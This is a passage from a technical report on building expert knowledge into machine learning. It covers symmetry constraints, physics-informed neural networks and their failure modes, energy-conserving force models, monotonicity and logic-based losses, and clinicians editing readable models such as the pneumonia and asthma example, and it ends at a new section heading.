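For digits, suppose that each of the ten makes up a tenth of the data and that every upside-down 6 is a possible 9. The 6s and 9s then fall into shared orbits that hold 20% of the data, half with each label. The model must get one half wrong, so the floor is 10%. Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that was invariant to quarter turns and mirror flips:

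| Test images | Ordinary network, % correct | Symmetric network, % correct | Predicted ceiling, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, all digits | 96.6 | 92.5 | 90 |
| Printed 6s | 94.9 | 63.1 | 50 |
| Printed 9s | 96.1 | 76.2 | 50 |
| Handwritten, all digits | 98.2 | 96.2 | not given |
| Handwritten 2s | 98.6 | 91.8 | not given |

The symmetric network beat its predicted ceiling on printed digits, probably because in some fonts an upside-down 9 isn't quite a 6, so the two don't share an orbit. That prediction is only as accurate as the expert's knowledge of which inputs can occur. It is easier to overlook that a flipped handwritten 2 can look like a 5, and a designer who had thought only about 6s and 9s would not have expected errors there.

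The same group tested the bound in a robot experiment with different mixtures of two tasks. In the first, stacking blocks, a mirror-image scene calls for a mirror-image action. In the second, the robot must always push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, so the mirror symmetry is wrong. If a fraction c of the trials is stacking, the upper bound on a mirror-symmetric controller's success rate is 0.5 + 0.5c. The measured rates were close to this bound, while an ordinary network did about equally well on every mixture.

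When the answer is a number, an invariant model's mean squared error can't be lower than the variance of the true answers within each orbit, averaged over the orbits. If the true value is 2 for some input and 6 for its equally common mirror image, the best invariant answer is 4, which gives a squared error of 4 on each input. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends these bounds to the accuracy of a model's confidence estimates.

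A local mistake can also spread when a model plans a series of moves. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) gives the example of a grid in which the goal rotates about the centre but the obstacles stay fixed. The symmetry fails at the obstacles. The value of each square depends on the squares reachable from it, so the error spreads outwards from the obstacles and an agent with the built-in symmetry makes poor moves.

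### When the transformed inputs never occur

Extrinsic equivariance creates no such error floor, because it never forces the network to give the same answer to two real inputs whose correct answers differ. A flexible enough network can still represent the right function, but the constraint can make that function easier or harder to learn.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) found that building in a symmetry can help even when it is only a close substitute for the real one. Their network saw two pictures of three toy ducks and had to estimate how far the group had turned between them. Turning the picture is the same as turning the ducks only if the camera is directly overhead. A tilted camera could never take the turned picture. Even so, a network with the picture's rotation built in beat an ordinary one,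 especially when training data were scarce. In simulated robot tasks, the symmetric controller did worse as the camera dropped from overhead towards the table, with the sharpest decline between 30 and 15 degrees.

Building in a symmetry does harm when it removes a clue. In a variant of the cube-and-triangle task, Wang, Zhu and colleagues coloured the left and right sides of the workspace in different shades of grey. A mirrored scene could never occur, so the mirror symmetry was extrinsic. An ordinary network could tell left from right directly and succeeded 99.5% of the time. The symmetric network had to learn which shades belonged to which side, and succeeded 71.5% of the time.

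Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, found the same contrast in standard datasets. ModelNet40 is a collection of 3D models of everyday objects, nearly all in a standard orientation, which gives some information about the kind of object. A network without any rotation symmetry identified 78% of the objects correctly, against 60% for an equivariant one. The molecules in the QM7b dataset also have preferred orientations, but these carry almost no information about the molecules' properties. There, equivariance more than halved the error in predicting the dipole moment, an arrow that describes how charge is distributed in a molecule.

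They then turned every QM7b molecule so that its dipole moment lay along the same axis, and the ordinary network overtook the equivariant one. Only the orientations had changed, so this is good evidence that the outcome depends on whether orientation predicts the answer.

Equivariance can help even when the data contain hardly any rotated inputs. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from small parts of the input. In QM9, a molecular dataset, a classifier could distinguish original molecules from randomly rotated ones 98% of the time, but its accuracy was only 66% for small fragments of the molecules, where guessing would give 50%. Fragments do appear at many angles, so a network built to recognize them at every angle has less to learn. The evidence for this is indirect, but it would also explain Cohen and Welling's result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which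 objects are usually upright. Building in rotations and reflections lowered the error there from 9.45% to 6.46%, perhaps because edges and textures occur at all angles even when whole objects don't.

The strict benefit that Elesedy and Zaidi proved does not carry over to such datasets, because their proof assumes that transformed inputs are as common as the originals. Lawrence and colleagues show that without this condition, averaging a fitted linear model over the group can make it much less accurate, even if the true function is invariant. Averaging discards features that change under rotation, but such a feature may still be a useful stand-in for one that doesn't change, if the two are correlated in the data. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao and Montasser (2022) prove that when some transformed inputs never occur, a method can reach the best possible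 accuracy only if it treats original and transformed examples differently. Data augmentation doesn't do this either, because it adds the transformed copies to the training set without marking which examples are real.

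## Physical laws, logical rules and known trends as constraints on training

Experts know much besides symmetries. An engineer may know the equation for heat spreading through a pipe wall, and a doctor may know that a higher dose of a drug never makes its side effects less likely. Modellers can build some of this knowledge into an architecture, but they often add it to the loss as a soft constraint instead.

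### Writing an equation into the loss

Many physical laws are differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rates of change. In radioactive decay, for example, the amount u of a substance shrinks in proportion to what is left, so du/dt = −ku for some constant k. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced physics-informed neural networks, which learn to obey such equations during training. For decay, the network takes a time t and returns an estimate û(t). If the amount at the start is 1, the loss is

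loss = (û(0) − 1)² + λ · (1/M) Σ (û′(tⱼ) + k û(tⱼ))²

The data term, (û(0) − 1)², compares the network's output with the one known value. The bracket in the sum is the residual, which measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation at time tⱼ. Software can calculate the slope û′ exactly from the network's weights, so training needs no measurements at the M sampled times. Raissi and colleagues added the two terms, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1.

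A straight line, û(t) = a + bt, can stand in for the network to show one training step, with k and λ set to 1 and the equation sampled at t = 0 and t = 1. Training starts from a flat line with a = 1 and b = 0. This line has the right starting value but never decays, so the residual is 1 at both times and the loss is 1. The loss rises at a rate of 2 as a increases and 3 as b increases. Changing each parameter in the opposite direction by a tenth of its rate gives a = 0.8 and b = −0.3. The line now slopes downwards, and the loss falls to 0.185. The starting value has moved away from the correct value of 1 because only the equation term affected this step. No straight line can make both terms zero, but a network can represent a curve, and training repeats this step thousands of times.

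Raissi and colleagues tried the method on Burgers' equation, which describes a wave that steepens into an almost vertical front. With 100 known values from the start and edges of the problem, and 10,000 sampled points where the network was trained to satisfy the equation, its error was 0.07%. But the results were erratic. With the same 100 known values, the error was 27% at 4,000 sampled points and 0.07% at 7,000.

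### Failures when the equation is right

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, showed that training can fail badly on an easy problem even when the equation is correct. Their convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, describes a pattern that moves sideways at speed β without changing shape. They started with a sine wave, so the exact solution is the same wave, shifted. The network did well at low speeds, but its error approached 100% once β was above 10, even after extensive tuning.

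The network could represent the answer. When the researchers first trained it at a low speed β and then raised β in stages, the error at β = 30 fell from 90% to 2%. Adjusting the weight λ did not solve the problem, because a larger λ made the loss harder to minimize and a smaller one let the network violate the equation.

In a typical failure, the network outputs zero almost everywhere. Zero satisfies both the convection and decay equations, so the training loss penalizes it only for missing the known values at the start and edges. Researchers have since disagreed about why training settles on this solution.

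Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, attribute these training failures to rounding. Most neural networks use 32-bit numbers, and at that precision the training algorithm detects no further improvement and stops early. Training failed from all 2,000 random starting points they tried on the convection problem. When they continued training a failed network with 64-bit numbers, its error dropped steeply. Training with 64-bit numbers also solved all four standard test problems.

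Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, found that this remedy depends on having many sampled points. On a wave equation, 64-bit training succeeded with 10,201 points and failed with 144. The residual was small at the 144 points but large between them, as when a model overfits its training examples. When they added a penalty on how steeply the residual changes around each point, training succeeded with the same 144 points. On the convection problem, their method cut the error from about 0.7% to 0.0005% using less than a tenth as many points.

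Harder problems may also need different networks. In *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026) modelled ultrasound in liquid metal, where the pressure oscillates rapidly from place to place. Five existing kinds of network typically failed, even with 64-bit numbers and a better training algorithm, while a shallow network made of polynomials had an error of around 1%. To model the higher-frequency vibrations of a beam, they needed the new network, 64-bit numbers and the better algorithm together.

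These results complicate the report's earlier account of priors. Anyone could calculate the best compromise between the cardiologist's guess and the data, so the only danger was a bad guess. But a modeller who supplies a perfectly correct differential equation can still get a useless model, because training may not find the function that minimises the loss.

### A wrong coefficient can leave no trace in the loss

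Suppose the true decay constant is 1 but someone enters 1.5. A perfectly trained network would have zero loss but would predict that 5% of the substance is left at t = 2, when the real figure is 14%. A single measurement at t = 2 would expose the mistake, but many physics-informed networks are trained without such measurements, since the method's appeal is that it needs so few.

McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, tested this with a simulated fluid in a box whose lid slides sideways. They trained networks with a coefficient that was wrong by 5% to 100%. The resulting flows differed from those of correctly specified networks by 26% to 71%, though some of this difference may be ordinary variation between training runs, which was large in their tests on Burgers' equation. The losses did not reveal the error, since they were between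 0.0071 and 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for the correct coefficient.

They also devised a check that needs only the finished network. It looks for the coefficient that makes the network's residuals as small as possible. For the decay equation, that is

k̂ = −Σ û′(tⱼ) û(tⱼ) / Σ û(tⱼ)²

If k̂ is far from the documented value, someone probably trained the network with a different one. On Burgers' equation, the check raised a false alarm for 3 of 300 correct networks and caught every coefficient that was wrong by 2% or more. The check helps catch typing errors and mixed-up units. It can't detect an expert's mistake about the physics, because the documented and training values would then agree.

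### Comparisons with ordinary solvers

Engineers already have good ways to solve differential equations. The finite element method, for instance, divides a region into small cells and solves a simpler problem across them. A learned solver is worth having only if it does something these methods can't do as efficiently.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and compared its speed with a standard solver's. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster, but 60 of the 76 (79%) made an unfair comparison in at least one of two ways. Some timed a rough machine-learned answer against a very precise standard one, although the standard solver would also run faster at lower precision. Others chose a standard method that was far from the best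 for the problem. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard solvers, the standard solver was faster in seven. One claimed speed-up of 1,000 times shrank to seven times, and another became a tenfold slowdown.

McGreivy and Hakim excluded physics-informed networks from the count behind the 79% figure, although people sometimes cite it as a judgment on them. They considered it well established that standard methods are better when the equation and starting conditions are fully known. In a separate random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed networks, they found that only seven reported how much computation the networks needed compared with a standard solver. By contrast, of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. This suggests that researchers tend to report speed when it makes their method look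 good.

Later work has not overturned this judgement for routine problems. *Beyond PINNs* (2026) reports that finite element solvers are still considerably faster than the neural and hybrid solvers it tested. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a benchmark of eleven kinds of physics-informed network on 18 tasks, and eight of them came first on at least one task. An improvement on one equation is therefore weak evidence that a method will do better on another. Raissi also co-authored *NewPINNs* (Chandran, Makki and colleagues, 2026), which uses a standard solver for the physics. The network proposes a state, the solver advances it, and the loss measures the difference between the proposed and advanced states.

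The case is stronger for inverse problems, in which part of the equation is unknown. If nobody knows k, a modeller can let training adjust it along with the weights, and a few measurements of u will determine it. The modeller still has to assume the equation's form, but not the value of k. According to *Beyond Data-Driven* (2026), the networks' competitive advantage lies in inverse problems and in combining equations with scattered measurements. McGreivy and Hakim doubted even this advantage, because older grid-based methods seemed to do as well. Huang and colleagues give less credit to claims about inverse problems that omit a comparison with established methods.

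Physics-informed networks have also found previously unknown solutions. Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, searched for cases in which a smooth flow becomes infinitely steep in a finite time. Some of these solutions are so unstable that the slightest disturbance destroys them, so a simulation that moves forward in small time steps drifts away from them. The team built known symmetries and the solution's behaviour at great distances into the network's architecture, and left the equation itself in the loss. For two solutions of a simplified fluid model, the largest residual was around 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. The team claimed no gain in speed and stressed that they were not proposing a general-purpose solver. A follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), confirmed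 a further solution for flow through porous material.

### Conserving energy by construction

A penalty reduces violations of a law but does not rule them out. In molecular simulation, small violations can add up, because the program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms slightly, and repeats this many times.

One kind of model predicts the potential energy V of the whole arrangement of atoms and calculates each force as the negative slope of V. For one atom with mass m, position x, velocity v and acceleration a, the total energy is ½mv² + V(x), and its rate of change is

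v · (ma + V′(x)) = v · (F + V′(x))

This is zero whenever F = −V′(x). The total energy therefore stays constant whatever the network's weights are, apart from small errors from simulating the motion in discrete time steps. This guarantees only that energy is conserved. If V is inaccurate, the forces will be too.

The other kind of model predicts the forces directly, as three extra numbers per atom, so the forces may not be the slope of any energy function. Suppose an atom travels round a circle of radius 1, and the model's error adds a force of 0.01 in the direction of travel. The atom gains 2π × 0.01, or about 0.06 units of energy, on every lap, and about 63 units after 1,000 laps. An energy function couldn't produce such a force, because V is the same each time the atom returns to its starting point.

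Predicting forces directly is still popular because skipping the calculation of slopes makes it two to three times faster. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of force within one large model with no built-in rotational symmetry. The model predicted which materials are stable almost equally well with either kind, with accuracies of 97.7% for forces derived from an energy and 97.6% for direct forces. Direct forces did worse on tasks that depend on the fine shape of the energy. For heat conduction, which depends on how atoms vibrate, their error score was 0.197, compared with 0.119 for forces derived from an energy. Bigi and colleagues note that direct-force models often fall short on practical tasks even when their errors on test data are no higher than those of models that derive forces from an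 energy.

They recommend using direct forces alongside conservative ones. A modeller can train a network on direct forces first, which is quicker, and then fine-tune it to derive forces from an energy. *The dark side of the forces*, an earlier study by Bigi, Marcel Langer and Michele Ceriotti, showed that a simulation can also use direct forces for most of its steps and conservative forces for the rest, and still recover accurate physical quantities. The study also found that it was difficult to find a molecule's resting shape with inaccurate direct-force models, but almost no trouble with accurate ones.

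Energy conservation is a good case for a hard constraint because the true forces in these problems come from an energy, so the constraint excludes no correct answer. Data augmentation is not a practical substitute because, as Bigi and colleagues point out, energy conservation cannot easily be expressed as transformed copies of the training examples.

### Known trends

Experts often know the direction of an effect but not an equation for it. A monotonicity constraint expresses this knowledge, for example by requiring that the predicted risk of a side effect not fall as the dose rises.

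To guarantee that the predicted risk never falls as the dose increases (a hard constraint), a modeller can require every weight on the paths from the dose to the output to be zero or positive, and use only activation functions (the curves applied between layers) that never decrease. The effect of the dose on the output is then a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so it can't be negative. For a soft constraint, the modeller samples doses and patients and adds a penalty wherever the predicted risk falls as the dose increases.

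An invented trial shows where the benefit comes from. Four groups of ten patients take increasing doses, and 1, 3, 2 and 5 of them have a side effect. The observed rates are 10%, 30%, 20% and 50%, so the middle two are in the wrong order. The closest rates that never fall are 10%, 25%, 25% and 50%. If the true rates are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, this correction halves the total squared error, from 0.03 to 0.015. In general, replacing two estimates in the wrong order by their average reduces the squared error by

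2d(t − s) + 2d²

where d is half the gap between the estimates, and s and t are the true rates at the lower and higher dose. This is always positive if the rule is true, because t is then at least as large as s. With larger groups, the estimates are rarely in the wrong order and the constraint has little left to correct.

A rule that predicted risk must never fall as the iron dose rises may be false for some patients. Extra iron harms people who already have too much, but it helps people whose anaemia comes from a lack of iron. Suppose anaemic patients' risk of a hospital stay is 30% with no iron, 20% with a low dose and 10% with a high dose. The best a model can do under the rule is to predict 20% for all three. A doctor using these predictions would conclude that iron makes no difference to the patients who need it most. Adding anaemia as an input doesn't help, because the rule applies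 to each kind of patient separately.

Checking the overall trend could miss this mistake. If nine patients in ten are not anaemic and their risks are 10%, 15% and 20%, the risks for the whole population are 12%, 15.5% and 19%, which rise with the dose as the expert said. The expert could avoid the problem by limiting the rule to patients with normal or high iron.

### Logical rules

Some knowledge concerns which combinations of answers are possible. A hospital might have a model that gives each patient a probability p of disease A and a probability q of disease B, and a specialist might say that every patient in the clinic has exactly one of the two. Semantic loss turns such a rule into a penalty. It treats the model's outputs as independent probabilities, adds up the probability of every combination that the rule allows, and takes the negative logarithm. For the specialist's rule,

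semantic loss = −ln[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

If p is 0.7 and q is 0.4, the allowed combinations have a total probability of 0.54 and the loss is 0.62. Changing p to 0.8 and q to 0.3 lowers the loss to 0.48. The formula contains no label, so the hospital can apply it to thousands of undiagnosed patients. Minimizing the loss pushes the model to assign a high probability to one disease and a low probability to the other. This helps if the model already favored the correct disease, but makes it more confident in its mistake if it favored the wrong one.

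Two ways of writing the same rule always give the same semantic loss, because the formula depends only on which combinations are allowed. This is an advantage over improvised penalties. For example, the penalty (p + q − 1)², written to enforce "exactly one", is also zero when both probabilities are 0.5, so a model could satisfy it without favoring either option.

If some patients have both diseases and are labelled with both, the usual loss for those labels is −ln p − ln q, which is lowest when both probabilities are 1. Semantic loss is infinite there, because the rule does not allow both diseases. If the modeller adds the two losses with equal weight, the total is lowest at p = 1 and q = 0.5, or the other way round. The model is then certain of one disease but gives the other only a 50% chance, even though these patients are labelled with both.

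With a weight of λ on the rule, the model gives the neglected disease a probability of 1/(1 + λ), or 91% when λ is 0.1. Adding data from more of these patients doesn't change this probability, because each patient adds a penalty as well as a label. For the prediction to move closer to the labels as the labelled data grow, the modeller has to lower λ.

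## Readable models that experts can inspect and correct

The constraints in the last two sections require experts to state rules before training, but experts can't anticipate every rule a model will need. Someone planning a study of pneumonia, for example, would probably not think to tell the model that asthma must not lower the predicted risk of death. The alternative is to first train a model that experts can read, then let them correct what it has learned.

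### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each input. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.) Another method produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

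The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used this prediction of lower risk to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually prompt treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The project therefore used logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

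### One curve per input

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible kind of readable model, the generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. If p is the probability of death, the model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The left-hand side is the log odds, which expresses a probability so that contributions can be added. β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one input, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the log odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The last sum covers a few pairs of inputs that act together, and an expert can view each pair as a heat map. In the pneumonia model, for example, cancer adds the most risk for the youngest patients, while among patients without cancer the risk rises with age.

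The average risk of about 10% corresponds to log odds of −2.2. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1, so an 86-year-old with such a fever has log odds of −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. If the asthma curve subtracts 0.5, the prediction for the same patient with asthma is 21%. Without changing the other curves, a doctor can set the asthma curve to zero, which restores the 30%, or redraw it to add 0.5, which gives 41%.

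The additive model's readability did not make it less accurate on the pneumonia data. On 4,352 test patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, and two less readable methods that combine many decision trees had 0.846 and 0.849. The additive model had 0.854 without pairs and 0.857 with ten pairs. For the logistic regression, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into bands, such as 40–54 and 55–63. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model those bands instead of the original numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so the bands accounted for much of the gap between it and logistic regression.

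The approach suits tables whose columns mean something to an expert. A curve for a single pixel of an X-ray would be useless, and concept bottlenecks, which the next section covers, are one response to that problem. A model can also have too many terms to read. On a hospital readmission task, the additive model matched the best competitor but had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues looked at the terms that contributed most to individual patients' predictions instead of trying to read them all.

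### Keeping the suspect input and editing its curve

*Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) recommends keeping a suspect input such as asthma during training, letting the model become as biased as it can, and only then editing the input's curve. Deleting asthma beforehand can move its effect to related inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that asthma's curve would subtract 0.5 and that wheezing has no effect of its own, but 60% of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 10% of the others. Without asthma as an input, the model will use wheezing as a substitute and subtract roughly 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.25 for it, leaving the misleading pattern where a doctor is less likely to look. If asthma stays in during training, its own curve captures the whole effect, and the doctor can remove it all at once.

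The edit usually lowers accuracy on test data from the same hospitals, because asthmatic patients there did die less often. Caruana points out that the unedited model is the right one for an insurer, who wants to know how patients will do with their usual care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care, which no test on these records can measure.

The records can't show how far to raise the asthma curve, because almost every asthmatic patient in them received intensive treatment. If a doctor redraws the curve to add 0.3 when the true figure is 0.8, the data won't reveal the mistake. An edited curve is a hard constraint, so it carries the risks described in earlier sections.

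In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) presented GAM Changer, a program that lets experts edit such curves on screen. A physician on the team used it on a model that predicted which of 26,564 children at a large hospital would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The temperature curve had a peak at 96°F, which the physician replaced with a straight line because there is no physiological reason for a child at 96°F to be in more danger than one at 95°F. The curve also dipped between 103°F and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had delayed treatment while they waited for fever-reducing drugs to work, so the physician flattened the dip to keep the model from underestimating how sick these children were.

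The program shows how each edit changes accuracy for subgroups such as girls or older patients. It also keeps a reversible history in which experts can record their reasons. These features help a second expert question an edit, but they can't prove that the first expert's explanation was correct. It is easy to think of explanations for a readable curve. For example, Caruana and colleagues noticed that pneumonia risk jumped at age 67 and suggested that retirement might have changed people's insurance or activity. They also warned that such details could come from overfitting or from correlations with other inputs, and that the curves don't show causes.

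### Asking clinicians before showing them the data

An expert who sees a curve first may simply find a reason to accept it. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, avoid this by collecting the experts' judgements separately. They worked with records of 24,508 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital and predicted which of them would die there. The method has five steps:

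1. An algorithm builds many small decision trees and turns them into rules. Each rule picks out a group of patients, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure and poor responsiveness. A second algorithm keeps the most useful rules, in this case 126.
2. Clinicians rate each group's risk of death relative to all patients, on a five-point scale, without seeing how many died. Fifteen clinicians did this, in 41 minutes on average.
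3. The researchers rank the rules twice, by the average rating and by the actual death rate.
4. They investigate the rules whose two ranks differ most.
5. They fit the model again, with a penalty on the rules where clinicians and data disagree.

In one version of the last step, the loss is

total loss = Σ L + λ Σ (|Δₖ|/SDₖ) · |cₖ|

where L measures the prediction error for each patient, cₖ is the weight of rule k in the model, Δₖ is the difference between its two ranks, and SDₖ is the spread of the clinicians' ratings. If the ranks differ by 40 and the spread is 0.8, the penalty factor is 50. If the clinicians agree more closely, with a spread of 0.4, it is 100. A simpler version drops the most disputed rules altogether.

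The investigation found problems in the data and also in the clinicians' judgement:

| Group of patients | Clinicians' rating compared with the data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest responsiveness score | Too high | Patients with a breathing tube, whom staff couldn't assess, had the lowest score by default |
| High blood oxygen ratio | Too low | The rule mostly picked out patients with a breathing tube |
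| Over 80 but otherwise stable | Too high | Clinicians overestimated the effect of age |
| High urea or bilirubin in the blood | Too low | Clinicians underestimated known risk factors |

The subtlest problem involved the oxygen ratio, which was missing for 54% of patients. The researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6, so a rule that selected values above 336.67 excluded everyone with a missing value. Most of the patients it selected had breathing tubes. The death rate was 13% for those with tubes and 4.6% for those without. The clinicians were right that a high ratio is a good sign, but in the model the rule served as a proxy for breathing tubes, which the dataset didn't record.

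### Results inside and outside the original data

Dropping the disputed rules made the model less accurate on test patients from the original dataset. Gennatas and colleagues then tested the model on a later release of the database, which contained the same patients with some variables recoded, and on new patients from the following four years. Dropping the most disputed rules improved accuracy on both, but accuracy fell again when they kept only the 53 least disputed rules.

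On the later release, models without the disputed rules also reached their best accuracy with about 400 training patients, while models with all the rules needed about 800. These counts include only the patients used to fit the weights; the algorithm had already used about 17,000 patients to find the rules.

A modeller who chose λ by testing on enough patients from the original dataset would set it to zero, discarding the clinicians' advice. More data corrected an expert's mistaken prior in earlier sections, but here more data of the same kind would lead the modeller to reject advice that was right. Gennatas and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ on separate data, ideally from another institution.

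Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, used the same method in children's intensive care. Their model predicted whether a child would come off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later, and 25 clinicians rated its 46 rules. Leaving out the three most disputed rules lowered the AUC from 0.817 to 0.814 in the original unit, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised it from 0.791 to 0.799 in a second unit. The researchers considered that gain too small to matter clinically. Both units belong to the same academic health system, so this was a weak test of whether the model would work elsewhere.

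Most of that gain came from leaving out one rule, which picked out lightly sedated children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours. Clinicians rated these children's chances of coming off it as good, but none in the training data did so successfully. The researchers suspect that the clinicians misread the question and imagined children whose doctors already thought them ready. Even if they did, their disagreement exposed an unreliable rule, because 20% of such cases succeeded in the first unit's test data and 40% in the second unit.

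A larger system gave a mixed result. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used second-by-second vital signs from 1,702 patients in Guangzhou to warn of dangerous falls in blood pressure or oxygen. They extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, and used an algorithm to cut these to 389. Three experts scored each rule for plausibility, and the team removed rules that were both implausible and among the least accurate. Fifteen experts then revised the remaining 180.

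The team tested the system on 4,177 Boston patients using the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of events caught. The expert-revised system scored 0.53, and the forest scored 0.48 at its best setting. The system scored higher because fewer of its alerts were false. The F1 scores imply that about 74% of its alerts were correct, compared with 53% for the forest. But it caught only 1,045 of 2,529 events, compared with the forest's 1,109, and its median warning time was 20 minutes instead of 40. A ward that cares most about early warning might prefer the forest. The team also pruned the rules and retuned their thresholds, so the experts' revisions may not account for the whole improvement.

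Reviewing rules seems easier for experts than writing them. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) asked an expert to list conditions that should predict unplanned hospital or clinic visits, such as fever with fatigue, joint pain and cough. The expert's list caught none of the visits in diaries from 214 patients. Rules learned from the diaries did only a little better, catching 6 of 32 critical entries in the test data and raising 122 false alarms. Two oncologists found most of the learned rules reasonable and suggested improvements, but the team could test only one of them. With that change, a larger share of the rule's alerts were correct, but it caught fewer events.

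### When the expert and the data disagree

The penalty in expert-augmented learning applies to every disagreement between clinicians and the data, whoever is right. In Gennatas and colleagues' study, it weakened the rules distorted by breathing tubes, but also the rules about patients over 80, where the data were probably right. Dividing by the spread of ratings makes this worse when clinicians share a misconception, because the rules that contradict a unanimous mistake then receive the heaviest penalty. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that expert input does not help the model in that case.

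Knowing how patients were treated can settle some disputes. The asthma pattern made sense once researchers knew that asthmatic patients went straight to intensive care. This kind of explanation probably applies often, because doctors' decisions carry a lot of information about patients. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021) describes networks trained on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data, such as charges for the tests and treatments that clinicians ordered. With the first day's charges, the networks predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used full medical records. A model given such data can learn what doctors already believed about a patient and how they responded.

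New data can expose coding errors and chance patterns. Gennatas and colleagues recovered the missing breathing-tube data from the later release and confirmed that the responsiveness scores were misleading. Among patients with very low scores, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one. Data from other hospitals could test whether stable patients over 80 do as well as the Boston records suggest. But new data would not have corrected the asthma rule, because any hospital that treats asthmatic patients promptly will produce the same pattern.

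A randomized trial could separate the effect of asthma from the effect of treatment, but it would mean withholding intensive care from some patients doctors believe are in danger. Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical. Digitale and colleagues suggest using differences between clinicians instead. If some doctors take children off the ventilator earlier than others do, comparing outcomes for similar children could show whether the earlier attempts were safe. This would also help with a weakness in the study's label, which counted "no attempt" as a failure and so mostly captured when doctors chose to act. A later section covers wrong targets of this kind.

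### Do readable models help people catch mistakes?

The asthma case suggests that people will notice a model's errors if they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. They all saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The formula used either two or eight features, such as floor area.

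People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its advice, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Participants who saw the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than those who didn't. Too much information seems to have caused this, because the difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a note saying the apartments were unusual.

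These participants judged one prediction at a time, while the pneumonia researchers examined a whole model before anyone used it. Laypeople may also differ from specialists. Later studies of specialists' tools have mostly evaluated convenience. For example, seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer found it easy to use, but that doesn't show they would find the right errors.

People may correct a model's mistakes better if they make their own judgment before seeing it. In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. The clinicians in Gennatas and colleagues' study also made their judgments first, rating each group of patients before they knew how many had died.

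## Training a model on experts' concepts and reasons

The clinicians in the previous section could judge a temperature curve or a rule about age because each described something they recognized. An X-ray or a film review isn't divided into columns with familiar meanings, such as temperature or age. But an expert who labels one usually has a reason and can record it. Without the reason, the model may learn a shortcut (also called a spurious feature), which predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model.

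### Marking the words that justify a label

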